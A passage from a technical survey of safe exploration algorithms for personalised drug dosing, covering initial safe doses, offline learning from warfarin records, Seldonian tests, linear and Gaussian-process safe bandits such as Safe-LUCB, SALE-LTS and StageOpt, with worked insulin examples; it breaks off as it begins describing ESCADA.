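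Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, apply a per-decision limit to a baseline that is a random mix of actions. At least one action in the mix must be as good as its average, so an acceptable action always exists. If a clinic gives half its patients a dose that helps 50% and the other half a dose that helps 90%, the average is 70%, and the better dose meets the 63% requirement. But the learner doesn't know in advance which dose is better, so it may violate the limit, which in a trial would mean giving a patient a substandard dose. Das and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the expected number of violations instead of ruling them out.

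### Why the learner can't start from nothing

A learner with no data and no assumptions about the drug cannot rule out any dose-response curve. Whatever dose it picks for the first patient, that dose is harmful under some possible curve, so no algorithm can guarantee the first patient's safety without outside knowledge. Khezeli and Bitar make this point about their own constraint, then assume that the learner has a safe action to start with.

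A bound on how strongly the drug can act can serve as the outside knowledge instead of a list of safe doses. Suppose a patient's glucose is steady at 170 mg/dl and one unit of insulin can't lower anyone's glucose by more than 100 mg/dl. A dose of up to one unit then keeps it at 70 or above, even though nobody has tried insulin on this patient. The bound has to cover the most sensitive patient, as in Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, so the initial safe set is usually small.

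If the initial safe set contains a single dose and the limit equals that dose's expected outcome, the learner has no margin for trying anything else. Khezeli and Bitar therefore require the limit to be strictly below the known benefit of the baseline.

### Where the first safe doses come from

Zero or the lowest available dose is the natural starting point when toxicity is the only concern, but it often fails when the patient's response must stay between two limits. If a meal would raise a patient's glucose from 130 to 310 mg/dl without insulin, a zero dose breaks the upper limit of 180. Even the lowest available dose may be too high for a very sensitive patient. A 2 mg tablet of warfarin counts as a low dose in the replays, but it is four times the right dose for a patient who needs 0.5 mg.

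The labelled range has more evidence behind it, because it reflects trials and long use, but it describes patients in general. Each dose in warfarin's typical range of 2 to 10 mg a day is safe for some patients but not for all. The older patient on amiodarone in the earlier example needs about 2.4 mg, so the top of the range would be about four times too much. For patients with the most sensitive combinations of genes, almost the whole range is too high. An algorithm that treated the entire range as its initial safe set could overdose these patients with its first recommendation.

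A dosing formula narrows the range to one dose per patient. The usual insulin calculator, for instance, adds a part for the meal to a correction for the current glucose $G$:

$$d = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{\text{carbohydrate ratio}} + \frac{G - T}{\text{correction factor}}$$

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is the fall in glucose per unit. For a 60 g carbohydrate meal, a glucose of 130 mg/dl, a target of 112.5 mg/dl, a ratio of 12 and a correction factor of 50, the dose is 60/12 + (130 − 112.5)/50 = 5.35 units. If the patient's true ratio is 15, the right dose is only 4.35 units. The extra unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dl, from the target to 62.5 mg/dl, and the patient becomes hypoglycaemic.

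*Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022) describes high uncertainty in these settings as the norm, and *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods* (2022) states that wrong settings can lead to doses that are too high or too low. Even if every setting is right, a patient who overestimates the carbohydrate in a meal will get too much insulin. A formula's output is a reasonable centre for the initial safe set, but because of these errors, a designer needs evidence that the formula has worked for that patient before counting its output as safe.

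Past prescribing sometimes provides evidence that a dose is safe to start with. If a patient has taken the same warfarin dose for six months with a steady INR, that history supports the dose more strongly than any formula, because it comes from the patient who will take the next dose. It can go out of date when the patient starts another medicine or changes diet. New patients have no such history, so a learner has to rely on what doctors prescribed to other people.

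Kazerouni and colleagues assume that the benefit of the baseline policy is known, since an organisation usually has plenty of data on its current practice. They add that this data may provide little information about other actions. If doctors have always given patients over 80 a low dose of warfarin, the records show how well low doses work at that age but not how well medium doses would work. Current practice can also be good on average but bad for some patients. For example, the fixed medium dose in Bastani and Bayati's replay was too high for a third of the patients.

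Confounding, where something that influenced the doctor's choice of dose also influenced the outcome, is harder to notice than missing data. Suppose a clinic treats 100 robust and 100 frail patients but doesn't record who is frail. A low dose causes bleeding in 5% of robust and 15% of frail patients, and a high dose in 10% and 40%. The doctors give the high dose to 90 of the robust patients and 10 of the frail ones, and the low dose to everyone else.

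| Dose | Robust patients | Frail patients | Expected bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 10 | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| Low | 10 | 90 | 0.5 + 13.5 = 14 |

The high dose now looks slightly safer in the records, with bleeding in 13% of patients against 14%. A learner trained on these records might put the high dose in its initial safe set for everyone, and a frail patient would then face a 40% risk of bleeding. Ten times as many records of the same kind would only increase the learner's statistical confidence in the wrong answer. Recording frailty would solve the problem in this example, but doctors also base doses on many things that are never recorded.

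### Learning a dosing rule from records

Offline learning goes beyond copying past practice by looking for a better rule. The main difficulty is judging a rule that nobody has used yet.

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, do this by reweighting past results. If $p_i$ is the probability with which the old policy chose the action in case $i$, and $\pi(d_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability with which the new policy $\pi$ would choose it, then the estimated average reward of the new policy is

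$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{r_i}{p_i}\, \pi(d_i \mid x_i)$$

Suppose a clinic gave a high dose to a random 5% of 1,000 similar patients, and 30 of those 50 did well. To estimate the success rate of a new policy that always gives the high dose, we count each success 20 times, because only one in 20 patients received that dose. The estimate is 30 × 20 / 1,000 = 60%. It uses outcomes from only 50 patients, so it is much less certain than an estimate that used outcomes from all 1,000.

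Jagerman and colleagues' algorithm keeps using the old policy until the lower confidence limit on the new policy's performance is at least as high as the upper limit for the old one. With their settings, the probability of wrongly switching to a worse policy at any given time is at most 10%. They designed the method for tasks such as web search, where a computer chooses the results and can log the probability of each choice. Doctors don't record such probabilities, so an analyst has to estimate them from the recorded facts, and unrecorded reasons for choosing a dose, such as frailty, make the estimates wrong. If doctors never gave a dose to some kind of patient, reweighting the records can't show its effect on those patients.

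*Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* tested offline learning on the records of 5,700 patients. It simulated three old policies. One gave each patient a low, medium or high dose at random, and the other two followed published formulas, with and without genetic data. It then trained two learning methods using only the dose level the old policy chose for each patient and whether that level was right. In 30 repetitions, each with a fifth of the patients held back for testing, the learned rules picked the right level for about 62% to 63% of patients without using genetic data, even when they were learned from random doses.

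The learned rules are not very convincing as an initial safe set. They were wrong for more than a third of patients, and large errors counted the same as small ones, as in Xiao's basic scoring. Giving everyone a medium dose was right for 54% of patients in Bastani and Bayati's replay and 62% in Xiao's, so the learned rules may be only slightly better than the simplest rule.

The study also provides little evidence about confounding in real prescribing. Its old policies were random or followed formulas based on recorded facts, so their doses couldn't depend on anything missing from the records. The study lists unobserved confounding as a limitation.

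It does test how well the usual methods judge an untried rule, because the public records show the rule's true accuracy. One reweighting method estimated 33% for a rule whose true accuracy was 62%. Another, applied to a rule learned from the genetic formula's choices, gave an average estimate of 74% when the truth was 63%, and its estimates ranged from 44% to 100% across the repetitions. Overestimating is the more serious error because it could lead a hospital to adopt a rule that is worse than its current practice, while underestimating only delays a good rule. The simplest method, which keeps only the cases where a randomly chosen dose matches the new rule's, was off by less than three percentage points on average.

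### Testing a new rule before anyone uses it

Thomas and his co-authors take a more cautious approach to changing a patient's treatment on the basis of old data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call their algorithms "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The constraint is

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

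where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm $a$ produces from them, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour. The users choose $g$ and $\delta$. For insulin, $g$ is positive if the new policy leads to more low blood sugar than the patient's current one. In Thomas's words to UMass Amherst, the user can tell the machine not to "make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia".

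The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a promising policy and the other to test whether that policy meets the constraint with enough confidence. If the test fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the patient stays on the current policy.

The split limits the chance that an unsafe policy passes the safety test by luck. Suppose 20 policies are all unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, an algorithm that tests all 20 has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier and longer account of the framework, shows that this risk can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. Testing a single policy on fresh data keeps the risk at 5%.

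The test can use strict or approximate statistics. Suppose each of 60 days of test data has a score for low blood sugar between 0 and 1, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores in that range, gives a 95% margin of error of 0.16. Student's t-test gives 0.02, but it assumes the average score is roughly normally distributed. The 2017 paper calls algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian" and recommends them where data are too scarce for strict bounds. Its own algorithm for sequences of decisions is quasi-Seldonian.

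The approximation may be unreliable for hypoglycaemia because severe lows are rare. A policy that causes one every two months could go 30 test days without any. The data would then show no variation, and a t-test would give zero uncertainty about the policy's risk.

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated patients whose insulin calculators it could adjust. In 200 trials it never switched to a policy that increased low blood sugar, and it found safe improvements with between one and five months of data. A standard algorithm, which penalised low blood sugar in its objective but had no constraint on it, often proposed policies that made it more common. The penalty only lowers a policy's score, so a policy that causes low blood sugar can still score well if it reduces high readings enough, or if the lows happen to be missing from the data.

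This source of a safe starting policy has one clear advantage over the warfarin records, which is that the data come from the patient whose dose will change. But the constraint only forbids making things worse. If a patient's current settings cause hypoglycaemia on one day in ten, a new policy that does the same will pass. The constraint also applies to the average day, so a policy could cause more hypoglycaemia on days with exercise and less on other days. A month of data from ordinary days is also a poor guide to how the policy will work when the patient is ill. The group was not ready to try the insulin algorithm on real people, according to Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors*.

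## Expanding the safe set with a linear model

An initial safe set protects the first patients, but it often leaves out the best dose. To enlarge the set, the learner has to predict the effects of untried doses. A linear model provides these predictions and a limit on how wrong they are likely to be.

### From outcomes to permitted doses

In each round the learner fits a model to the outcomes so far and works out which other models are still plausible. It then finds the doses that are safe under every plausible model and picks one of them.

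Suppose a patient with type 1 diabetes eats the same breakfast every day and usually takes 5 units of insulin. Let $u$ be the number of units above or below 5. The model has two weights. The first is the gap between average glucose at the usual dose and the 112.5 mg/dl target, and the second is the change in glucose per extra unit. These weights multiply the entries of the context-dose vector $\phi = (1, u)$. If the breakfasts varied, the vector would also include the carbohydrate in the meal and the patient's glucose before eating.

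The learner estimates the weights by regularised least squares:

$$\hat\theta_n = V_n^{-1} \sum_{i<n} y_i \phi_i, \qquad V_n = \lambda I + \sum_{i<n} \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

Here $y_i$ is a glucose reading minus the target. The formula gives weights with small squared errors, and the constant $\lambda$ pulls them slightly towards zero so that the calculation also works with very few readings. The matrix $V_n$ measures how much evidence there is about each combination of dose and context. Suppose the patient has taken 4.5 units at 20 breakfasts and 5.5 units at another 20. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the estimated glucose is 130 mg/dl at 5 units and falls by 40 mg/dl with each extra unit.

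Other weights fit the same 40 readings almost as well. The learner treats $\theta$ as plausible if

$$\sqrt{(\theta - \hat\theta_n)^\top V_n (\theta - \hat\theta_n)} \le \beta_n$$

The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is longer in directions where data are scarcer. If the patient had taken exactly 5 units every day, the ellipsoid would be narrow in the direction of the average glucose at that dose and very long in the direction of the effect of an extra unit.

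The number $\beta_n$ sets the size of this region. The usual formula comes from a 2011 theorem by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári:

$$\beta_n = \sigma \sqrt{k \ln \frac{1 + (n-1)M^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the size of the random variation, $k$ is the number of weights, and $M$ and $S$ are upper bounds on the lengths of the context-dose vector and the weight vector. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the region then contains the true weights in every round. For example, if doses are between 3 and 7 units, $M^2 = 1 + 2^2 = 5$. With $\sigma = 10$, $S = 50$ and a 5% risk of error, $\beta$ is about 62 mg/dl after 40 breakfasts.

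The learner permits a dose only if it is safe under all the weights in the region. There are infinitely many of them, but the lowest and highest predictions for any dose are simply

$$\phi^\top \hat\theta_n \pm \beta_n \lVert \phi \rVert_{V_n^{-1}}, \qquad \lVert \phi \rVert_{V_n^{-1}} = \sqrt{\phi^\top V_n^{-1} \phi}$$

The first term is the model's estimate. The weighted norm measures how unfamiliar the dose and context are, given the data so far, and $\beta_n$ converts it into a margin in mg/dl. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that all plausible weights give predictions within these two bounds, and some weights on the edge of the region reach each bound.

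With limits of 70 and 180 mg/dl, the learner permits three of the five doses below:

| Dose (units) | Estimate (mg/dl) | Margin | Range | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 170 | ±22 | 148–192 | No |
| 4.5 | 150 | ±14 | 136–164 | Yes |
| 5 | 130 | ±10 | 120–140 | Yes |
| 5.5 | 110 | ±14 | 96–124 | Yes |
| 6 | 90 | ±22 | 68–112 | No |

The estimate for 6 units is within the limits, but its range extends below them. Suppose the patient takes 5.5 units at 20 more breakfasts and the estimated weights stay the same. The margin at 6 units shrinks to 16 and the range becomes 74 to 106, so the dose enters the safe set before the patient has taken it. The range for 4 units still extends above 190, because readings at 5.5 units provide little information about lower doses.

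The weighted norm is the same square root that Xiao's UCB score for warfarin used as a bonus, but here it makes unfamiliar doses harder to permit. Afsharrad and colleagues use the lower end of the same kind of range to check that a new action keeps the required share of the baseline's benefit. If no action passes this check, their algorithm returns to its cautious mixture with the baseline.

The margins are wide because the region has to hold for all doses in all rounds. An ordinary 95% interval, which covers one dose at one moment, would be about ±7 instead of ±22 for the average at 6 units, and with it the learner would have permitted that dose straight away.

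A safe set needs a valid confidence region, because if the true weights lie outside it, the learner may permit a harmful dose. Reducing $\beta$ to speed up learning is therefore risky here, though it can work when there are no safety limits. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* that a linear UCB rule still learns with any fixed positive value in place of $\beta$, provided that the set of actions has a smoothly curved boundary, like a ball. In their simulations, the rule learned at the predicted rate even when the region missed the true weights in most rounds. On a polygon, though, too small a value can leave the rule stuck on a poor action, and a list of separate doses also lacks the curved boundary that the proof requires.

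### Safe-LUCB: random doses first

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, combine this kind of safe set with the UCB rule. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, minimises a loss whose average is $\theta^\top \phi$, under the constraint

$$\theta^\top B \phi \le L$$

where the designer knows the matrix $B$ and the limit $L$. The learner observes only the loss and works out from it whether an action is safe. In a clinic, this would mean inferring side effects from how well the drug works, using a known relation between the two. A system that measured side effects directly could fit a separate model to them.

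Safe-LUCB starts with a burn-in that chooses at random among the actions that would be safe under any weights of length up to $S$, namely those with $\lVert B\phi \rVert \le L/S$. Unlike the burn-in of C3T-Budget, this one never tries an action that might be unsafe under these assumptions. The algorithm then builds the safe set from all its data and picks the permitted action with the lowest plausible loss, which is the UCB rule adapted to minimize a loss.

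The random phase ensures that the data cover every direction. A learner that always takes the action that looks best may gather hardly any data elsewhere, so the safe set stops growing. In a simulation by Amani and colleagues with two-dimensional actions, the safe set included the best action after 1,054 random rounds, but without the random phase it still excluded that action after 50,000 rounds.

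For a patient who eats three meals a day, 1,054 rounds would mean almost a year of random doses. The simulation isn't about insulin, so this figure doesn't apply to insulin dosing, but it shows that starting safely can take a long time. Safe doses can also work poorly, and choosing among them at random ignores what the learner already knows.

The required length of the random phase depends on the safety gap, the distance between the limit and the expected toxicity of the best allowed action. Amani and colleagues prove that, for small gaps, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of random rounds needed. The designer has to know the gap, or a lower bound on it, to set the length in advance. They also test a variant, GSLUCB, that estimates a lower bound during the random phase and stops the phase once it has enough data. Over 20 simulated problems with 15 actions each, GSLUCB performed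 almost as well as the version that was given the gap.

This is a problem for drugs whose benefit and toxicity rise together, because the gap is usually zero for them. Safe-LUCB can still run, but its random phase has to grow with the planned length of the run. A run eight times as long needs about four times as many random rounds. When patients differ, Amani and colleagues' guarantee of efficient learning requires a positive gap in every round and at least one action that the learner knows to be safe. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the gap.

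### SALE-LTS: aiming for a target

Target-range dosing largely avoids the zero-gap problem because the target lies well inside the limits. *Safe Linear Leveling Bandits* (Demirel, Ozdemir and Tekin, 2021) presents SALE-LTS for this kind of dosing. SALE-LTS requires the expected outcome to stay between two limits and permits doses as in the breakfast example. It also keeps the initial safe set available in every round, so it always has a dose to recommend.

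To choose among the permitted doses, SALE-LTS uses Thompson sampling. It draws a random vector $\eta$, usually from a normal distribution, and shifts the estimated weights:

$$\tilde\theta_n = \hat\theta_n + \beta_n V_n^{-1/2} \eta$$

The shifts tend to be largest where the data are scarcest. The algorithm then recommends the permitted dose whose predicted outcome under the shifted weights is closest to the target.

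In the breakfast example after 40 readings, the learner permits doses from about 4.2 to just under 6 units. Suppose the shifted weights give a glucose of 140 at 5 units and a fall of 25 per extra unit. The best dose would then be 5 + (140 − 112.5)/25 = 6.1 units. That is above the permitted range, so the learner gives just under 6. The random draws guide exploration only within the permitted range.

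Demirel and colleagues tested SALE-LTS on the 30 virtual patients of the UVa/Padova simulator, a widely used model of type 1 diabetes. They learned a separate model for each patient. Each patient had 30 different meals and received 15 recommendations for each one. The meals contained 20 to 80 g of carbohydrate, and starting glucose ranged from 100 to 150 mg/dl. For the initial safe set, they used an insulin calculator that they had tuned to each patient until at least 99% of its doses were safe.

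The table compares the calculator, SALE-LTS and the same algorithm without its safety mechanism. The first round contains the first recommendation for each meal, 900 in total.

| Method | Safe in first round | Safe overall | Average glucose overall (mg/dl) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned calculator | 99.8% | 99.8% | 123 ± 17.5 |
| Without safety mechanism | 75.6% | 96.9% | 110 ± 19.8 |
| SALE-LTS | 99.9% | 99.9% | 115 ± 9.9 |

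Without the safety mechanism, about 220 of the first 900 doses left glucose outside the limits, and most of these caused hypoglycaemia. The first round accounted for one fifteenth of the doses but about half of all unsafe outcomes. This is strong evidence, at least in simulation, that the early rounds are the most dangerous.

The safety mechanism shows less benefit when compared with the calculator. In the first round, the difference between 99.9% and 99.8% is about one dose in 900. SALE-LTS began by staying close to the calculator, which was already safe and better tuned than those real clinics usually have. The algorithm did improve control within the limits, bringing glucose nearer the target and making it vary less.

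A smaller experiment gives some idea of performance without the tuned calculator. Clinicians and SALE-LTS each saw the doses and outcomes of 20 past meals for each of five virtual patients, then recommended doses for 20 new meals. The algorithm received no feedback during the test. Its doses were safe 92% of the time, well short of 99.9% but better than the 85% for an ordinary calculator and 59% for the clinicians. All the failures were high readings.

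The simulator uses differential equations, so glucose in its patients isn't exactly linear in the dose. SALE-LTS still worked, probably because each patient had a separate model and the doses stayed within a moderate range. The result is weaker evidence of how a linear model shared by many patients would perform.

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, also base safe algorithms on random draws. Their S-COLTS algorithm draws random weights for both the benefit and the constraints, finds the best action under those weights, and then moves that action towards a known safe one until it meets the constraints with high probability. This saves a lot of computation when an action has many components, but little for a single dose, because a program can check every dose on a fine scale.

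### Limiting the outcome itself

Safe-LUCB and SALE-LTS constrain the expected outcome, so random variation can still take an individual patient past the limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano use a realised-outcome constraint instead, in an algorithm called High-Probability Constrained UCB. They assume that the toxicity of dose $d$ in a patient with context $x$ is

$$y = g(d)\,\big(c(x) + \varepsilon\big)$$

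Here $c(x)$ is the average toxicity of the full dose, $\varepsilon$ is random variation, and $g(d)$ is the share of the full effect that dose $d$ produces. Because $g(d)$ multiplies both $c(x)$ and $\varepsilon$, higher doses also have less predictable effects.

Suppose the toxicity limit is 0.5 and the full dose has an average toxicity of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The full dose meets a constraint on average toxicity, but about 31% of patients would exceed the limit if toxicity is normally distributed. In a linear model, halving the dose halves the average and the standard deviation, to 0.2 and 0.1, so only about 0.1% of patients would exceed the limit. The constraint on average toxicity allows both doses and does not favor the lower one.

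A single stricter limit on the average would be enough if the variation were the same at every dose. When the variation grows with the dose, the margin should grow too, because a margin wide enough for the full dose would be needlessly wide for a tenth of it.

Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore put the margin inside the constraint. If $\kappa$ measures the size of the variation at the full dose and $\delta$ is the tolerated risk, a dose is acceptable if

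$$g(d)\left(c(x) + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le L$$

For a risk of 1%, the square root is about 3.03. This is somewhat stricter than necessary for normal variation, where 2.33 would be enough, because the formula covers every distribution whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal one.

#### The first dose

Before any data arrive, the learner doesn't know $c(x)$. It does have an upper bound on the length of the toxicity weights and another on the length of the context vector, and $c(x)$ can't exceed the product of the two. Call this product $c_{\max}$. If the learner puts the worst case into the constraint, the first dose must satisfy

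$$g(d_1) \le \frac{L}{c_{\max} + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

Take a limit of 0.5, a variation of 0.1, a tolerated risk of 1%, a worst-case toxicity of 1 and a linear response. The first dose is then

$$\frac{0.5}{1 + 0.1 \times 3.03} \approx 0.38$$

or 38% of the maximum. Without random variation it would have been 50%. A patient whose true toxicity is 0.2 could safely take 0.5/(0.2 + 0.303), or 99%, and so gets less than two fifths of the dose that this patient could have had.

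#### How the dose rises

As data arrive, the learner divides each toxicity reading by $g(d)$ to estimate the toxicity of the full dose. A reading of 0.06 at 30% of the full dose, for example, gives an estimate of 0.2. The learner fits a linear model to these estimates and replaces $c_{\max}$ with the highest toxicity still plausible for the current patient.

Suppose all patients are alike, their converted readings average 0.2, $\lambda$ is 1 and the risk of an estimation error is 1%. The algorithm then permits about 57% of the maximum dose after 9 patients, 79% after 99 and 92% after 999. The permitted dose rises quickly at first, but the last few per cent take a very long time.

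The algorithm also makes an optimistic estimate of the benefit, as a UCB rule does. The learner gives the highest dose that the safety calculation permits if this estimate is positive, and no drug if the estimate is negative.

#### Simulated cases and batteries

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one that constrains only the expected toxicity. Their algorithm exceeded the toxicity limit in 0.02% of rounds, while the other exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, with the highest rate at the tightest limit.

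These figures almost certainly come from the synthetic experiments. The results table doesn't identify the data, but it covers ten limits from 0.1 to 1.0, and the experiments on real data used only 0.1 and 0.2. Each synthetic experiment ran for 10,000 rounds, so a violation rate of 0.02% is about two violations per run, compared with 1,300 to 2,400 for the other algorithm. The contexts and true weights were random vectors. If the contexts were centred on zero, as seems likely, about half of the simulated cases had a negative average toxicity, which makes little sense for a drug.

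The comparison mainly shows how much the two constraints differ. The other algorithm was never guaranteed to keep individual outcomes below the limit, and Dragazis and Pacchiano themselves call a direct comparison not entirely appropriate. It is still useful for anyone who might assume that a limit on the average protects each patient.

For real data, Dragazis and Pacchiano used NASA records of ageing lithium-ion batteries rather than patient records. Electric current stood in for the dose, the change in voltage for the benefit and temperature for the toxicity. A language model turned each battery's recent history into 2,048 numbers that served as the context. The researchers fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated its weights as the truth when they tested the algorithm on the rest. This guaranteed that the linear assumption held, so the experiment couldn't show what happens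 when it fails. They leave a thorough study of clinical data to future work.

### What the guarantees assume

High-Probability Constrained UCB relies most heavily on knowing the response curve $g$. Dragazis and Pacchiano suggest estimating it from earlier studies of the population, but such a curve may not fit the individual patient, and a new drug has no such studies. Suppose the patients in the last example tolerate up to 80% of the maximum dose well, and toxicity climbs steeply above that. From readings below 80%, the algorithm would keep estimating a full-dose toxicity of 0.2, and after a little over 100 patients it would give doses above 80% with no warning of the steep rise.

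Dividing by $g(d)$ also assumes that random variation shrinks along with the dose. But part of the variation in a blood test comes from the laboratory and stays the same at every dose. If the laboratory error is 0.05, then at a tenth of the full dose the estimate of full-dose toxicity is off by about 0.5, which is as large as the limit. The learner would then get much less information from low doses than the model implies.

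All three algorithms also need an upper bound on the random variation and on the weights. In the first-dose example, a patient with a full-dose toxicity of 1.5 instead of the assumed maximum of 1 would have an average toxicity of 0.58 at the first dose, which is above the limit. If the variation is 0.3 instead of 0.1, a patient with a full-dose toxicity of 1 faces a risk of about 16% instead of 1%. Higher bounds protect against this but lower the starting dose. Raising the worst-case toxicity from 1 to 2 cuts the first dose from 38% to 22%. The assumption about tails matters too, because the effects of a drug that does nothing to most patients and causes a violent allergic reaction in a few don't follow a normal distribution.

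The model only has to be linear in its weights, so the designer can add entries to the context-dose vector, such as the square of the dose or the dose multiplied by a measure of kidney function. Without a product of the dose and a patient measurement, a shared model like the one in SALE-LTS would assume that an extra unit changes the outcome by the same amount in every patient. Each added entry adds a weight to estimate. Going from 2 weights to 10 more than doubles the part of $\beta$ that comes from random variation, so the safe set grows more slowly. If the designer leaves out an entry that matters, more data narrows the margins but doesn't remove the resulting error.

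Dragazis and Pacchiano extend their method to nonlinear toxicity functions, but the designer must specify in advance a family of functions that contains the true one. The learner then judges each dose by the highest toxicity predicted by any function in the family that still fits the data. The response curve $g$ must still be known.

Another option is to accept some violations. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, point out that algorithms with no violations depend on a known safe action and on confidence regions for a linear model, which general prediction methods don't provide. Their algorithm works with many kinds of prediction model and limits the total amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget, without subtracting the amounts by which other rounds stay under it. In simulations of a drone and a building's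 control system, this total was six to nine times lower than with earlier methods of this kind. It wasn't zero, so in dosing, some patients could still get a dose that breaks the limit.

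## Expanding the safe set with a smooth dose-response curve

A linear model can predict the effect of a dose far from any that the patient has taken, because it assumes that the response follows a straight line. Real dose-response curves bend, so a line that fits well between 4 and 6 units of insulin may be badly wrong at 9. A weaker assumption is that a small change in dose has a limited effect. With this assumption, the learner can predict little about distant doses, but it can show that doses close to a well-tested one are safe and then move outwards step by step.

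### From a tested dose to its neighbours

The designer sets a steepness limit $K$, the most by which one unit can change the expected outcome in either direction. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant. For any two doses $d$ and $d'$ in the same context,

$$|f(x,d') - f(x,d)| \le K\,|d' - d|$$

Suppose a patient has often taken 4 units with the same breakfast, and the confidence interval for the average glucose is 150 ± 10 mg/dl. The safe limits are 70 and 180 mg/dl, and changing the dose by one unit changes the average by at most 25 mg/dl. The average at 4 units could be as high as 160, so the upper limit allows a dose change of (180 − 160)/25 = 0.8 units. It could be as low as 140, so the lower limit allows a change of (140 − 70)/25 = 2.8 units. Both limits must hold, so the learner uses the smaller change and certifies every dose from 3.2 to 4.8 units.

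Now suppose that one unit really lowers this patient's glucose by 15 mg/dl. The ideal dose for a target of 112.5 is then 4 + 37.5/15 = 6.5 units. If every new interval is also ±10 and centred on the true average, the learner gets there like this:

| Dose measured (units) | Average glucose (mg/dl) | Highest dose certified (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 140–160 | 4.8 |
| 4.8 | 128–148 | 6.08 |
| 6.08 | 109–129 | 7.63 |

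The ideal dose enters the safe set only after the third measurement. Each measurement is an interval of ±10 mg/dl, which takes about 16 readings if readings have a standard deviation of 20 mg/dl. At one reading per breakfast, all three measurements take 48 breakfasts. A Gaussian process can reduce this number, because readings at 4 units also provide information about the response at 4.8 units.

The upper limit restricts increases in insulin, even though insulin lowers glucose, because the steepness limit applies to rises as well as falls. The learner therefore cannot rule out that 5 units would produce an average of 185. If the designer adds the fact that more insulin never raises glucose, only the lower limit restricts an increase, and the first measurement certifies doses up to 6.8 units, including the ideal one. This shortens the example by 32 breakfasts, but the step is 2.8 units instead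 of 0.8, so an error in the steepness limit does more harm.

### SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, combined a steepness limit with a Gaussian process in an algorithm called SafeOpt. One of their examples was medical treatment that has to stay comfortable for the patient. SafeOpt requires the expected value of every action it tries to stay above a threshold $h$. It adds a new action $a'$ to the safe set if some action $a$ already in the set satisfies

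$$l_n(a) - K\,|a - a'| \ge h$$

where $l_n(a)$ is the lower end of the confidence interval for $a$.

SafeOpt then looks for two kinds of action in the safe set. A potential maximiser is an action that could still be the best. A potential expander is an action that would let SafeOpt add at least one new action to the safe set if its value were at the top of its interval. SafeOpt tries whichever of these actions has the widest interval.

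This can waste trials. In the breakfast example, 3.2 and 4.8 units are equally far from the tested dose and so equally uncertain. The rule does not favour 4.8, although a glucose of 150 already suggests that the patient needs more insulin. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) likewise criticises SafeOpt for expanding the safe set in all directions, even those already known to be worse.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which first expands the safe set and then uses a UCB rule to look for the best action. StageOpt can also model benefit and safety as separate curves. On artificial problems with 100 trials per run, it expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good actions sooner.

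The same researchers tried StageOpt on a patient with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), using electrical stimulation of the spinal cord through a 32-channel electrode to improve the patient's grip. The algorithm ran 564 trials over 10 weeks without using an unsafe stimulation pattern. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region, and after about 400, its patterns were better than the physicians' best choice.

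This is rare evidence from a real patient, but from only one. StageOpt also assumes that the patient's response stays the same, so natural recovery over the 10 weeks could account for some of the gain. A therapist can switch off one stimulation pattern and soon try another, which isn't possible with a drug that stays in the body for hours. For example, 564 trials of insulin, one at each of three meals a day, would take 188 days.

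GoOSE, introduced in 2019, expands the safe set only where needed. Another algorithm proposes an action, and if GoOSE can't yet certify it, GoOSE first tests actions already certified as safe to determine whether the proposed one is safe. Demirel and colleagues object that this doesn't work for treatment, because a patient can't take several test doses before the real one. If the proposed dose for today's breakfast is 6.5 units, the patient can't first eat the same breakfast twice to test 4.8 and 6.08 units, and the next meal will probably contain a different amount of carbohydrate. All three methods also limit the outcome on only one side, which isn't enough for insulin.

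The safe set can be expanded without a steepness limit. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) presents a version of SafeOpt that has no such limit and permits an action if the Gaussian process's interval lies on the safe side of the threshold. The StageOpt paper recommends the same change when the limit is hard to estimate, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also relies on the Gaussian process alone. Safety then depends entirely on the kernel and the width of the intervals.

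### How ESCADA chooses a dose

Demirel and colleagues designed ESCADA for target-range dosing with one dose per round and a context that can change every time. For each meal it begins with a Gaussian process fitted to the earlier meals, which gives an interval for the expected glucose at every dose:

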